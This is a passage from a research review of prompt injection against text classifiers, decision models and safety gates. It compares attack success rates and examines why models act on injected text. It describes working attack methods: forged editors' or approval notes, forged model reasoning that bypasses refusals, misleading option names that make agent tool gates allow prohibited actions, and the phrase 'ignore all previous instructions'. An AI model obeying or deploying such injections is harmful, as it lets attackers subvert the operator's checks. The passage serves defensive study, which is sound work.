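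Yao and colleagues also repeated their test on an easy task, sorting encyclopedia entries into companies, athletes, animals and films, and on a harder one, sorting questions from Yahoo Answers into four overlapping categories. Each task had 1,800 attacked calls per system. Kimi-K3 produced 36 hijacks on the easy task, about 2%, and 337 on the harder one, roughly a fifth of the eligible calls. Qwen3.8-Flash produced 52 and 521. The two tasks used different injected texts, so difficulty may not explain all of the increase. On the easy task, gpt-6-luna was hijacked much more often than the other two systems. It produced 739 hijacks, about 41%, even though it sorted 99.5% of the entries correctly without injected text.

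The share of the input that the attacker writes seems to matter in the agent experiment. When Jev started with a clear preference for the right action, Wu and Lim's adaptive attack succeeded in 1 of 468 cases where the attacker's text was a small part of a longer document, and in 4 of 29 where it made up most of the input. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases where Jev was already close to undecided. These are small groups that Wu and Lim picked out after seeing the results. Controlling most of the input is not necessary in general, since Yao and colleagues got their hijacks with a line or two attached to articles of up to 1,200 characters.

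Success rates also depend on which wrong answer the attacker needs. Lan and colleagues found that injected texts placed after the material changed Jev's answer to a wrong one in 46% of samples, and to the intended wrong one in 42%. Birur and colleagues also tested whether separate attacks on the same record could produce every possible wrong answer. Among records with at least five wrong answers, this worked for 66 of 103 on gpt-6-luna but only 1 of 105 on Jev 1.13. A spammer facing a two-way filter has an easier task because "non-spam" is the only wrong answer.

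The studies also use different denominators. Birur and colleagues leave out every record that the model misjudged on its own. Yao and colleagues leave out an article only if the model had already given it the attacker's label, so they still count articles it had misfiled under a third topic. GLiNER2.5 answered only 65% of the records correctly, which leaves 715 of its 990 pairs, presumably the easier ones. Whether a study counts several attempts as one matters more. The best single text of Lan and colleagues produced the intended answer on 30% of Jev's samples, but at least one of their four texts did so on 42%. For the news articles, gpt-6-luna got 24% of calls wrong, but at least one version succeeded on 93% of articles.

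The injection rate reported for a single model can vary widely with the test. On Jev 1.13, the success rate for a chosen answer is 1.8% in the agent cases, 7.5% for the nine fixed texts on 16 tasks, 37% for the tailored search on those tasks, and 42% in *DecisionRobust* when success with any of four texts counts.

The tailored search succeeded about 20 percentage points more often against some models than against others with nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to resistance. Updating a model can fix some failures and introduce others. Of the 981 pairs that both versions of Jev initially answered correctly, 107 were redirected only on version 1.13 and 57 only on the newer 1.14. Birur and colleagues also found that gpt-6-luna was somewhat harder to redirect through ordinary chat than through the Decisions API.

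### Commands against false claims

"Ignore all previous instructions", the phrase that made prompt injection famous, is a poor attack on several of these models. In the most careful test, Wu and Lim added it to the front of an otherwise identical request. The request alone raised the probability of the attacker's action by about 0.043, and adding the phrase reduced that increase by 0.032, about three quarters. In 2,550 calls with the phrase, Jev never chose the attacker's action.

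Yao and colleagues found the same weakness on the news articles. The figures below are percentages of eligible calls that were hijacked. All three texts name the attacker's topic.

| Injected text | gpt-6-luna | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash | open-bosun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False note that editors have verified the topic | 50 | 21 | 16 | 84 |
| The same note, plus a sentence calling the label certain and asking for full probability | 95 | 99 | 97 | 87 |
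| An order to ignore all previous instructions, plus a statement of the answer and a demand for full probability | 2 | 4 | 14 | 75 |

Both of the stronger texts assert a false answer and ask for full confidence in it. They differ mainly in that one attributes the answer to the editors, while the other opens by telling the model to drop its instructions. On gpt-6-luna, the first succeeds 95% of the time and the second 2%.

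Yao and colleagues then tested the parts of the successful sentence separately, using 200 new articles and placing every injected text at the end. The false note alone hijacked 60% of eligible calls on gpt-6-luna, 27% on Kimi-K3 and 21% on Qwen3.8-Flash. Adding a short statement that the label was certain raised these rates to 87%, 90% and 79%, while adding an order to answer confidently instead raised them to 79%, 97% and 88%. An order to be confident therefore works about as well as a further claim when it is attached to a false claim about who has decided.

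Birur and colleagues report the largest gap between two injected texts. On gpt-6-luna, a plain command to disregard the question's criteria and select the target succeeded on 1.2% of pairs. A false review note saying that the decision had already been approved, followed by a command to return it, succeeded on 68.2%, or 57 times as often. On Jev 1.13, the note added 16.7 percentage points. Only the weaker text includes an instruction to ignore the criteria, although Birur and colleagues describe the two texts as giving the same command, with a forged record added to one. Wu and Lim's result suggests that this instruction may have lowered the success rate, so part of the 57-fold difference may come from the instruction and not from the forged record.

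Other results from the same experiments support this conclusion without relying on that comparison. The tailored search removed any part of a text that was not needed for it to succeed. After this step, 56% of the successful texts against Jev 1.13 and 48% of those against gpt-6-luna contained no instruction. When the experimenters let gpt-6-luna reason before answering, through its ordinary chat interface, the number of successful texts that consisted only of a command fell from 105 to 17, while a forged result from an earlier classifier became more effective, rising from 36% to 45%.

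Birur and colleagues suggest that decision models are built to read records in which review notes and earlier decisions matter, and that training a model to distrust orders in outside material does not teach it to doubt a claim that someone has already made the decision. They say their data support this explanation but do not establish it.

A false claim has to bear on the verdict to work. Wu and Lim introduced the attacker's request with an assertion that it was directly related to the material. Compared with a neutral introduction, this raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.003, far below the 0.02 they had set beforehand as the smallest effect that mattered.

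Not all models share the pattern. The order to ignore previous instructions still hijacked 75% of eligible calls on open-bosun. A single bare instruction generally redirected GLiNER2.5. In *DecisionRobust*, a direct order to select the attacker's answer worked on 20% of samples for Jev and 41% for OpenJEV. The most effective text against Bosun, at 32%, was the bare answer repeated over several lines. None of those four texts claimed that anyone had already made the decision, so Lan and colleagues cannot say whether such a claim would have worked better.

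Wang and colleagues' comments contained neither orders nor false statements about the case, yet they changed at least a third of the correct decisions on every model. A filter that looks for commands would let through both these comments and the false editors' note, which is grammatically a statement. A developer who tested gpt-6-luna only with commands to disregard its task would measure an attack success rate of about 1 or 2%, and might reasonably release a classifier that a two-sentence note can redirect 95% of the time.

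## Why does a model act on text it was only asked to label?

A false editors' note redirects gpt-6-luna far more often than an order to ignore its task does, but we can't tell from success rates alone what the model does with either text. There are three main explanations for why a model acts on injected text, and different ones may hold for different models or texts.

- Obedience: the model treats a sentence in the material as an order and carries it out.
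- Belief: the model treats a false statement about the label as evidence.
- Confusion: the model loses track of which text it is judging, or of who wrote which part of its input.

Here, "belief" means only that a false note raises the probability of the label it names, much as a true note would. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Injected text should work when it | It should stop working when the attacker |
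|---|---|---|
| Obedience | contains an order, even one unrelated to the label | replaces the order with a plain statement |
| Belief | makes a relevant and plausible claim about the label | makes the claim absurd, or the rest of the text clearly contradicts it |
| Confusion | imitates the form of a trusted part of the input | keeps the content but drops the imitation |

Most of the evidence comes from changing the injected words and recording the label. These experiments can show that a phrase changed the label, but researchers can only infer why from the model's behaviour. Causal evidence about the mechanism would require altering the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and checking whether the label changed with them.

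### Does the model obey orders?

An explicit order to drop the task rarely worked on gpt-6-luna, and nearly half of the tailored texts that redirected the model contained no instruction. This suggests that classifiers don't simply obey instructions in their input.

In the cleanest test, on Jev, Wu and Lim found that putting "ignore all previous instructions" before the attacker's request weakened it. The request after the phrase was identical, so the phrase must have caused the difference. Adding a marker that called the request important had a much smaller effect, lowering the probability of the attacker's action by 0.006. Rewriting the request in ordinary conversational language also lowered it by 0.006, though they had expected no loss. They add that the test does not establish how Jev represents the phrase internally.

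A well-known injection phrase may fail because models have been trained to refuse it. In the peer-reviewed conference paper *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) distinguish two ways for a model to resist an injected order. It can recognise that the order came from outside material and disregard it however it is worded, or it can recognise a wording that training has taught it to refuse. They argue that current models mostly do the second. If they are right, the failure of one well-known phrase is weak evidence of how a model would treat an unfamiliar order.

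Obedience may explain more of the effect on smaller models such as open-bosun, which the order to ignore instructions usually redirected. But the injected text also stated the answer, so this result can't show whether the model obeyed the order or believed the answer.

### Why belief is hard to rule out

A classifier is supposed to use the content of a text, including any statements about the text itself. If an email opens with "I want to complain about my mortgage", a program that routes complaints ought to use that sentence. A genuine editors' note about an article's section is also good evidence. A classifier that ignored everything in the text about the label would therefore do worse on inputs with no injected text.

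How far a note should move the verdict depends on who could have written it. Let $x$ be an article and $N$ a note calling it world news. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two topics after reading the note:

$$\frac{P(\text{World}\mid x,N)}{P(\text{Sports}\mid x,N)}=\frac{P(\text{World}\mid x)}{P(\text{Sports}\mid x)}\times\frac{P(N\mid\text{World},x)}{P(N\mid\text{Sports},x)}$$

The last fraction is how many times more often such a note appears on a world-news article than on a sports article. Suppose editors attach it to one world-news article in ten and, by mistake, to one sports article in 8,000. The fraction is then 800, which turns odds of 199 to 1 for Sports into about 4 to 1 for World. The false note moved gpt-6-luna roughly this far in the sports example. If instead anyone can submit articles, and one sports article in a hundred carries a forged note, the fraction falls to 10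 and the odds should still be about 20 to 1 for Sports.

The same response could be right in a newsroom's private database and wrong on an open website, even though the model receives identical text in both. An experiment that records only labels can't easily distinguish a model that is too easily influenced by text from one that responds reasonably without information about the text's source.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a legitimate change by its source. In their notation, the question fixes a rule $R$, the facts of the case are $F$, and the correct decision is $D^*=R(F)$. A change of decision is legitimate only if it can be traced to an authorised source that changed the facts. They call every other change a manipulation. The definition suits a help desk, where the software knows who wrote each reply, better than a program that receives an article as one block of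 text. Awkwardly, if a stranger's accurate correction leads the model to fix a mistake, the definition counts the fix as manipulation.

Their results complicate the belief explanation too. The comments that flipped about a third of Jev's correct decisions added no facts about the case, so the model accepted a bad argument about the facts it already had rather than a false fact.

If a model believes injected text, the text should have less effect when the rest of the evidence settles the answer. Birur and colleagues found this pattern when they compared complaint routing with the choice of a file to fix. But a model that only partly obeyed the text as an order would show the same pattern, so this behavioural evidence fits more than one explanation.

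### Measuring whether models separate instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how much a model's response to a sentence depends on where the sentence stands. They describe a model $g$ as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some data. Let $s$ be the developer's task, $d$ the data, and $x$ a short extra task called a probe. The separation score compares the model's outputs when the probe is in the data with its outputs when the probe is in the instruction:

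$$\operatorname{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples drawn from a distribution $p$. A model that joined both inputs into one string would score zero, because it would compute the same thing in both cases.

Nobody can calculate this directly, since a model has far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would almost never appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to identify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The word "murder" in the output shows that the model answered the question. If $w_i$ is this telltale word for example $i$, $y_i^I$ the output with the probe in the instruction,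 and $y_i^D$ the output with the probe in the data, the practical score is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{sep}}(g)=\frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } w_i\in y_i^I \text{ and } w_i\notin y_i^D}{\text{number of } i \text{ with } w_i\in y_i^I}.$$

They also report a utility score, the share of all probes that the model answers when the probes appear in the instruction. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instruction, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are moved into the data. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%, and its utility is 80%.

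On 9,160 examples, nine models available in 2024 scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B) at separating instructions from data, with GPT-4 at 20.8%. Gemma-2B's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the model answered only 36.7% of probes even when they were part of its instructions. Larger models did not separate the two better, and within some families they did worse. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models leave the probe unanswered because they struggle to do two tasks at once.

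The wording of the prompt made a large difference. GPT-4 rose to 95.3% with the best template, although it had also helped to generate the test examples. Fine-tuning brought the seven models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to an average of 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

The score is based only on outputs, so it cannot show whether a model mistook data for instructions or recognized the difference and answered anyway. Zverev and colleagues also had to use the system message as the instruction and the user's message as the data, and they acknowledge that developers train models to respond to users' requests.

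A classifier can act on text in its input without changing its label. In the crows example, four of the nine models answered the question, and all four also labelled the sentiment negative, which seems right for the paragraph. A model that never answered a stray question could still be misled by a false editors' note. A typed decision model returns only permitted answers, so it could not produce the word "murder", and the practical score does not apply to it.

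### Attention moving away from the instruction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that build up a representation of each token by taking weighted averages over other tokens. Components called attention heads compute the weights. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, studied the weights assigned by the last token of the input, which has the most direct influence on the answer. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they added up the weights $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ on the tokens $i$ of the developer's instruction $I$:

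$$\operatorname{Attn}^{l,h}(I)=\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{l,h}$$

With clean data, certain attention heads in Llama-3-8B put a lot of weight on the developer's instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, weight moved from the developer's instruction to the attacker's. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. They found these heads by running 30 generated sentences with and without a basic attack and keeping the heads whose weights clearly differed. Their strict selection rule kept about 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B.

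The study covered five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on tasks that included spam detection and sentiment analysis. The more successful kinds of attack left less total attention on the original instruction. Adding text that contained no attack lowered this attention only slightly, so longer input alone does not explain the distraction effect.

These measurements come from inside the model, but they are still correlations. A loss of attention to the instruction might cause the hijack, or it might follow from something earlier layers have done with the injected text. Holding the selected heads' attention on the instruction and checking whether the original answer returns would help settle this.

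The attacks in these tests all introduced a competing instruction, so the distraction effect fits cases where the model switches to the attacker's task. It less clearly explains a false editors' note, because the model still answers the developer's question and may pay it full attention while giving the wrong answer.

### Text that sounds like a trusted source

Chat models receive input with role tags that identify the source of each part, such as the developer, the user or an outside tool. In principle, a model uses these tags to determine whose instructions to follow. Ye and colleagues tested whether models track the tags internally or infer the source from the style of the text.

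Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a probe to identify the tag. Their probe is a simple linear classifier applied to the model's activations, unlike the probe questions of Zverev and colleagues. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only how the tags changed the activations. They then applied it to a conversation containing some of a model's private reasoning. On average, it gave the reasoning text an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's words.

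They also found that style outweighed the tag when text was written like a user's message. Four models represented such text as user text with an average probability of 76 to 88%, even inside tags that marked it as tool output.

Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to requests that a model should refuse. The forgery imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Rewriting it to keep the argument but remove the style cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. Replacing a plausible justification with an absurd one made little difference (63% versus 60%). If the argument had persuaded the model, the absurd version should have succeeded much less often, so the result is better explained by the model mistaking the forgery for its own reasoning than by it believing the argument.

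The classifier's reading also predicted whether an attack would succeed. Across 626 attempts with forged reasoning, the success rate rose from 9% in the group that looked least like reasoning internally to 90% in the group that looked most like it. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues added to web pages a command to send out a private file, using 212 different framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group that looked least like user text to 70% in the group that looked most like it.

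The rewriting experiment is causal evidence that style affects success, because the experimenters changed the style and tried to keep the argument the same. The claim about the internal mechanism is less secure because they did not directly change the activations, so style might affect the classifier's reading and the model's compliance separately.

Neither experiment involved classification, and role confusion cannot explain every hijacked label. If a developer puts an article and the question about it in the same message, both have the same role tag, so even a model that tracked tags perfectly could not use them to tell the two apart. A false editors' note in the article also does not need to sound like the developer to change the label.

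The two explanations can overlap, though. Some of the 212 framings stated that the command came from the user, and these accounted for all of the top 5% of readings as user text. A false statement about the source can therefore confuse the model about it. A note claiming to come from editors might work partly in this way and partly as evidence about the topic, and the label alone would not show how much each contributed.

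The other form of confusion is about which text to judge. Liu and colleagues' attacks exploited it when they supplied a second message for the model to classify. In the preprint *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that a moderation model's verdict could follow the harmfulness of another text in its input, while a bare command had no effect. This evidence is mainly behavioural, since copying activations between runs did not locate the mechanism.

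### What the inseparability theorem proves

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) approach the problem mathematically in their preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They ask whether a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way can ever guarantee that its important decisions, such as refusing a request, authorising a tool or routing a case, will not depend on irrelevant details of wording.

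Let $s$ be the trusted instruction, $u$ and $u'$ two untrusted texts with the same meaning for the task, and $Y$ the model's output distribution. Write $\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}$ for the part of the output that contains the important decisions. The property they want is

$$u\equiv_{\text{sem}}u'\;\Rightarrow\;\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}Y(s\Vert u)=\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}Y(s\Vert u').$$

A request written normally and the same request in base64, for example, should get the same decision. The theorem has three premises:

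- Untrusted text enters the computation that produces the decision, as it must in any useful classifier.
- The model can work out whether a representation came from trusted or untrusted text only from the representation itself.
- Each meaning has a vast or infinite number of possible encodings, and only training on a finite number of examples teaches the model to treat them alike.

The second premise comes with a formula. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling their representations apart is

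$$P_e^\star=\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

$\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best method would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee the property for every input.

The representations of single tokens in instructions and data overlap because a word like "the" starts out with the same vector in both. Pant and colleagues assume that the deeper representations, which depend on context, overlap too. They support this by comparing the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on system prompts and on user messages, but their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, does not show whether two distributions overlap. The system prompts and user messages also differ in content, not just source. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by putting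 the same text under every tag.

The proof shows that success on a finite set of examples does not guarantee success on all others. It does not show that a particular model must fail, so it does not support the paper's stronger claim that perfect prevention is "impossible". In Pant and colleagues' small experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five injections, though the wording and length of the replies changed. The researchers accept that this does not violate their property.

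The property also allows a decision to change when the meaning of the text changes. A false editors' note adds meaning, so the theorem does not cover the kind of attack that worked best on gpt-6-luna. But if a label counts as one of the important decisions, a model violates the property when an attack works in plain text and fails in base64. Birur and colleagues often saw this difference, which helps the defender.

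Pant and colleagues exclude designs that enforce separation, such as systems where an outside program makes the decision. They name *ASIDE* (2025) as an early step toward such designs. It rotates the initial vectors of data tokens by a fixed amount, so the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. This could reduce obedience and confusion by signaling to the model which words are data. But the model would still have to work out how much to trust a false note in the data.

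## Are fine-tuned classifiers immune?

A fixed-label classifier stores its task and labels in its weights, so its input contains only the text to judge. This is a strong reason to think injected text can't take over its instructions, since it has no instruction channel. But developers also fine-tune models that read a question, a list of label names or a set of rules along with each text, and attackers have redirected some of these more easily than general language models.

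### The case for immunity

A common fixed-label design starts from BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers. As Lan and colleagues note, a BERT classifier has an output layer made for one task and a fixed set of labels. Write $h(x)$ for the numbers that BERT computes from a text $x$. The output layer has learned weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each label $k$, and it gives that label the probability

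$$p_k=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h(x)+b_j}}.$$

A prompted classifier computes $f(s\oplus x)$, where the developer's instruction $s$ is in the same string as the text $x$. The formula above has no $s$ and no label names. A moderation program may store label 0 as "safe" and label 1 as "unsafe", but those words never reach the model.

Suppose a commenter ends an insult with "label this as safe". Like any other added sentence, this changes $h(x)$ and can change the verdict. Its effect depends on whether training comments with similar words had label 0 or label 1. The commenter cannot make the model drop moderation for another task. He also cannot reliably name the label he wants, because only accidental patterns in the training comments connect the word "safe" to output 0. If earlier commenters tried the same sentence and moderators marked their comments as unsafe, the next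 round of training can make the model more likely to flag comments that contain it.

This design prevents hijacks caused by following injected instructions, because the model has learned only one task. It also prevents the model from confusing the developer's words with the author's, because one author wrote the whole input. But the classifier can still treat injected text as evidence of the topic. A classifier trained on news may learn that articles containing the phrase "world news" usually belong to that topic. A hashtag with the wrong topic could then mislead it for the same reason that a correct hashtag would help it.

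### Language models trained for one task

Jatmo, a method that Piet and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to give language models the same protection. A developer takes a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions, and fine-tunes it on a single task. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), which retested the method, explains the reasoning that a model never taught to interpret arbitrary instructions should treat everything in its input as data.

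The experimenters fine-tuned two base models, LLaMA 2-7B and the much smaller Qwen 1.5-0.5B, using LoRA, which saves computing power by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same dataset, as an example of a vulnerable model that follows instructions. Jatmo attributes the protection to the base model never having learned to follow instructions, so training on labelled examples is not enough by itself. Its argument therefore does not cover a classifier that a company makes by fine-tuning a commercial chat model on its own spam.

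Even base models respond to some instructions, however. In 2020, OpenAI showed that the original GPT-3, a base model, could pick up a task from a description or a few examples in its prompt. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had no instruction training either, yet injected text changed many of their answers in the experiment by Branch and colleagues. Fine-tuning on one task should make a model less likely to pick up new ones, because every training example rewards the same task. But the training doesn't show the model how to handle injected text unless some of the examples contain it.

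A Jatmo-style classifier writes its label as a word, from the same vocabulary as its input. Language models tend to repeat words from their input, so an attacker who wants the label "non-spam" may get it by typing that word. A BERT classifier with numbered outputs has no label word for him to plant. Like older classifiers, a Jatmo model needs new training data for every task.

### Encoders that read their labels

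An encoder, such as BERT, turns text into numbers without generating any text. Several encoders on the market can take instructions, although people may assume otherwise because encoders cannot chat. These models accept the question and the possible answers as text, so one model can serve many tasks without retraining.

Yao and colleagues included a fine-tuned encoder in their test on news articles. It is a version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To classify an article, a program gives the encoder the article as the premise and, for each of the four topics, a hypothesis stating that the answer to the question is that topic. The encoder scores how strongly the article supports each hypothesis, and the program rescales the four scores into probabilities in the same way as for the option letters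 of Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

The encoder was not trained on this topic task, but it classified 90% of clean articles correctly, the best result of the five systems. Injected text hijacked it on 30% of eligible calls, twice the rate of Kimi-K3. On the easy task of sorting encyclopedia entries, it was hijacked in 456 of 1,800 attacked calls, more than eight times as often as either of the two general language models.

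An order to ignore all previous instructions, followed by the answer, hijacked the encoder on 49% of eligible calls, far more often than it hijacked the commercially served models. The false editors' note hijacked the encoder on only 38%, though it was by far the better attack on gpt-6-luna and Kimi-K3.

The encoder was trained only to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which may explain this result. If an article contains a sentence saying that the correct answer is world news, then the hypothesis "the answer is world news" does follow from the article. The words about ignoring instructions are irrelevant to that task. General language models have probably learned to resist that phrase, but the encoder's training would not have taught it to.

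This explanation does not account for one result. In a second run on new articles, the false note alone hijacked the encoder on 49% of eligible calls. Adding an order to answer with full confidence and not hedge raised the rate to 73%, the highest for any of the six texts in that run. The added sentence names no topic, so it should not make any hypothesis follow more clearly. Yao and colleagues did not investigate why it raised the rate.

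GLiNER2.5, a compact encoder that takes its question and options at run time, did worse in the experiments of Birur and colleagues. It answered 156 of 240 records correctly without an attack. For 153 of those 156 (98%), the attacker could obtain every possible wrong answer, using a separate text for each. These included all 93 records with five or more possible wrong answers. The attacker had this complete control over 77% of records for gpt-6-luna and about 20% for the two versions of Jev.

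The attacks on GLiNER2.5 were also simple. After the search removed unnecessary parts, 98% of the successful texts had a single component, such as a claim of authority or a statement of the answer. GLiNER2.5's low accuracy complicates the comparison, since a model that gets a third of the records wrong may have low confidence in its correct answers. Even so, the encoder design could count as a protection only if a more accurate model were far harder to redirect.

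Lan and colleagues tested a GLiNER2.5 model against ordinary edits, such as misspellings, synonyms and rewritten sentences, and against injected text. The ordinary edits succeeded 11.4% of the time, the lowest rate among the 30 models they compared. The injected text produced the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time. Testing with ordinary edits alone would have made the model look unusually robust.

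Part of the gap may come from how Lan and colleagues chose the edits. They created them by attacking Jev, then favoured those that also fooled more of the six models used for selection, which did not include GLiNER2.5. Edits aimed at a different kind of model may have failed to fool it. The injected texts came from four fixed templates that needed no such tuning, although the researchers also selected those for success on the six models.

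### Option names as a way in

In the preprint *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) tested five small encoders, with 151 million to 421 million parameters, as gates for AI agents. Before an agent runs a tool, such as a command that sends data to another computer, the gate reads the proposed action and a written policy and returns "allow" or "block". Each option has a short name and a written definition.

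The experimenters gave the permissive option a misleading name and left its definition, the policy and the proposed action unchanged. On the four models whose input includes the name, the gate then allowed between 93% and 100% of the prohibited actions. A search over 198 names showed that a name that worked on one model could also work on another.

This attack requires more access than a spammer or job applicant has, because the attacker must be able to influence the option names, for instance through a configuration file or a description that an outside tool supplies. But it shows that an encoder's weights alone don't determine its input, which also depends on the software library used to call the model. Some libraries include the option's name in the input, while others send only its definition, which prevents this attack.

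Like prompted classifiers, these small encoders take their task from text, but the same experiments suggest that they interpret their policies quite poorly. When Azizi and colleagues wrote a rule as a negation, saying that the destination did *not* end in the company's internal address, the gate blocked nothing on two of the policies. Describing the forbidden destination directly recovered some of the lost ability.

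### What the weights fix and what the model reads

The terms "fine-tuned", "encoder" and "classifier" don't show whether a model has an instruction channel. It is more useful to ask which parts of the task are fixed in its weights and which arrive as text with each input. The table starts with models that read only the material being classified and ends with models that read their whole task as text.

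| Kind of model | Example | What the weights fix | What the model reads each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-label classifier | A BERT spam filter | The task and its labels | The text to judge |
| Single-task language model | A Jatmo model | The task; the label is a word the model writes | The text to judge |
| Inference-based encoder | The encoder in the news test | How to judge whether a statement follows from a text | The text, the question and label descriptions |
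| Typed decision model | GLiNER2.5, Jev | How to choose among options | The text, the question and the options |
| Policy-following moderator | Llama Guard 3 | The job of moderating | The text and the written rules |
| Prompted classifier | Kimi-K3 with a prompt | General language ability, including following instructions | The text and the entire task description |

An attacker has more options further down the table. From the third row on, the input includes the label's name or description, which a text that mentions the label can match. In the last row, the attacker can also try to replace the task itself.

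The inference-based encoder had twice the hijack rate of Kimi-K3 on the same articles, although Kimi-K3 reads more of its task as text, so the table does not rank models by how often attacks succeed. Kimi-K3 is far more capable and may have learned to discount suspicious instructions. Moving a classifier up one or two rows can therefore make it easier to redirect if that also means using a weaker model.

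### Good words

Attackers can manipulate even a true fixed-label classifier by other means. In 2005, Lowd and Meek described "good word" attacks on spam filters, in which a spammer adds words common in legitimate email and leaves the original spam unchanged.

A simple statistical filter shows why this works. It starts from the general odds that an email is spam and multiplies them by one factor for each word $w_i$ in the message:

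$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

Suppose a filter estimates the odds that a message is spam at 400 to 1. The spammer adds six words, each three times as common in legitimate email as in spam. Each word divides the odds by 3, so together they divide them by 729, leaving odds of about 1.8 to 1 that the message is legitimate. The added words don't need to include a command or a claim about the verdict. The spammer can collect suitable words from ordinary email, and if he can send test messages to an account behind the same filter, he can learn which work best.

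A BERT classifier does not multiply word factors in this way, but added or altered words can still mislead it. TextFooler, developed in 2020 to test BERT, swaps words for others with a similar meaning. Lan and colleagues used it for some of their ordinary edits. Success rates for such edits need checking, because an edit can change the correct answer. On Jev, at least one edit changed the answer for 69.7% of samples. The figure fell to 36.6% after Lan and colleagues required two other language models to confirm that the edit had preserved the correct answer.

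Azizi and colleagues found something close to a good-word attack on their small encoders. They added ordinary server log lines that were irrelevant to the policy, such as a report that a request had succeeded in 143 milliseconds. The policy told the gate to block any irreversible action that the user had not approved. One encoder blocked every prohibited action under this policy before the log lines were added, but allowed 63% of them after six lines. Three unverified assertions, for example that the security team had approved the action in advance, brought the figure to 70%.

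Azizi and colleagues attribute this to how close the encoder's decisions were to the threshold. On three public datasets of prompt injections, jailbreaks and toxic messages, its correct decisions to block had a median probability of only 0.57. The threshold for blocking was 0.5, so a small shift was enough to reverse a decision. The log lines did not give the model a new task or any false facts about the case, and an instruction filter would have found nothing in them.

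The effect varied a lot between encoders. Across the six policies, six log lines changed at most 19% of correct blocks on the smallest encoder, but up to 94% on another. The experimenters also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a prompted classifier. The log lines changed at most 10% of its correct blocks on any policy, and the assertions at most 24%. These rates are much lower than those of most of the encoders, but a model that tends to block everything would score just as well, because its answers would be hard to change to "allow". Azizi and colleagues saw such a bias in a smaller Qwen model, so the comparison does not establish that the prompted model understood the policies better.

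### The same sentence on different classifiers

A direct test of immunity would compare a trained, fixed-label classifier with a prompted general language model on one task, such as detecting phishing emails. The experimenter would add the same injected sentence to the same emails and measure the share of phishing emails that each system stopped flagging. The difference would show how much a system's ability to follow instructions in its input matters.

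The preprint *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. It tested eight systems on the same injected texts: Jev, five general language models prompted as judges, and two specialised classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Each condition had 100 cases.

One of the texts was a bare statement about training examples. Adding it to phishing emails made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of those it had previously flagged, the largest effect in the study. The same statement made Prompt Guard 2, which looks for injections, flag more of the emails. Li and colleagues conclude that building a classifier for one purpose does not by itself make it robust.

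The result for Prompt Guard 2 fits the case for immunity, but the injected words still counted as evidence. Prompt Guard 2 is trained to detect injected text, so a statement written to influence its verdict may resemble the examples it was trained to flag. On this task, the statement happened to push the verdict away from the one it was written to produce. A small classifier trained on phishing emails would not necessarily react the same way, and none of the eight systems is a classifier of that kind.

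Llama Guard 3 is a weaker test of the claim than its name suggests. Li and colleagues group it with classifiers that return a label from a fixed list, but it is a language model, and Azizi and colleagues describe the original Llama Guard as a language model that Meta fine-tuned to judge messages against a written list of safety categories. That places Llama Guard 3 near the bottom of the table above, among the models that read their rules. It is also much larger than Prompt Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters compared with 86 million and 22 million for the two versions of Prompt Guard 2, and the researchers scored the two classifiers on different tasks. Any of these differences could explain why one sentence had opposite effects.

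Having no instruction channel may add little protection against crude commands. When Li and colleagues tested the moderation of harmful requests, telling the judge to ignore its question got no blocked request through on any system, including the prompted general models. False statements work better than such commands on prompted classifiers, and they could also mislead a fixed-label classifier if its training data had taught it to trust them.

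## How do content moderators that follow a written policy hold up?

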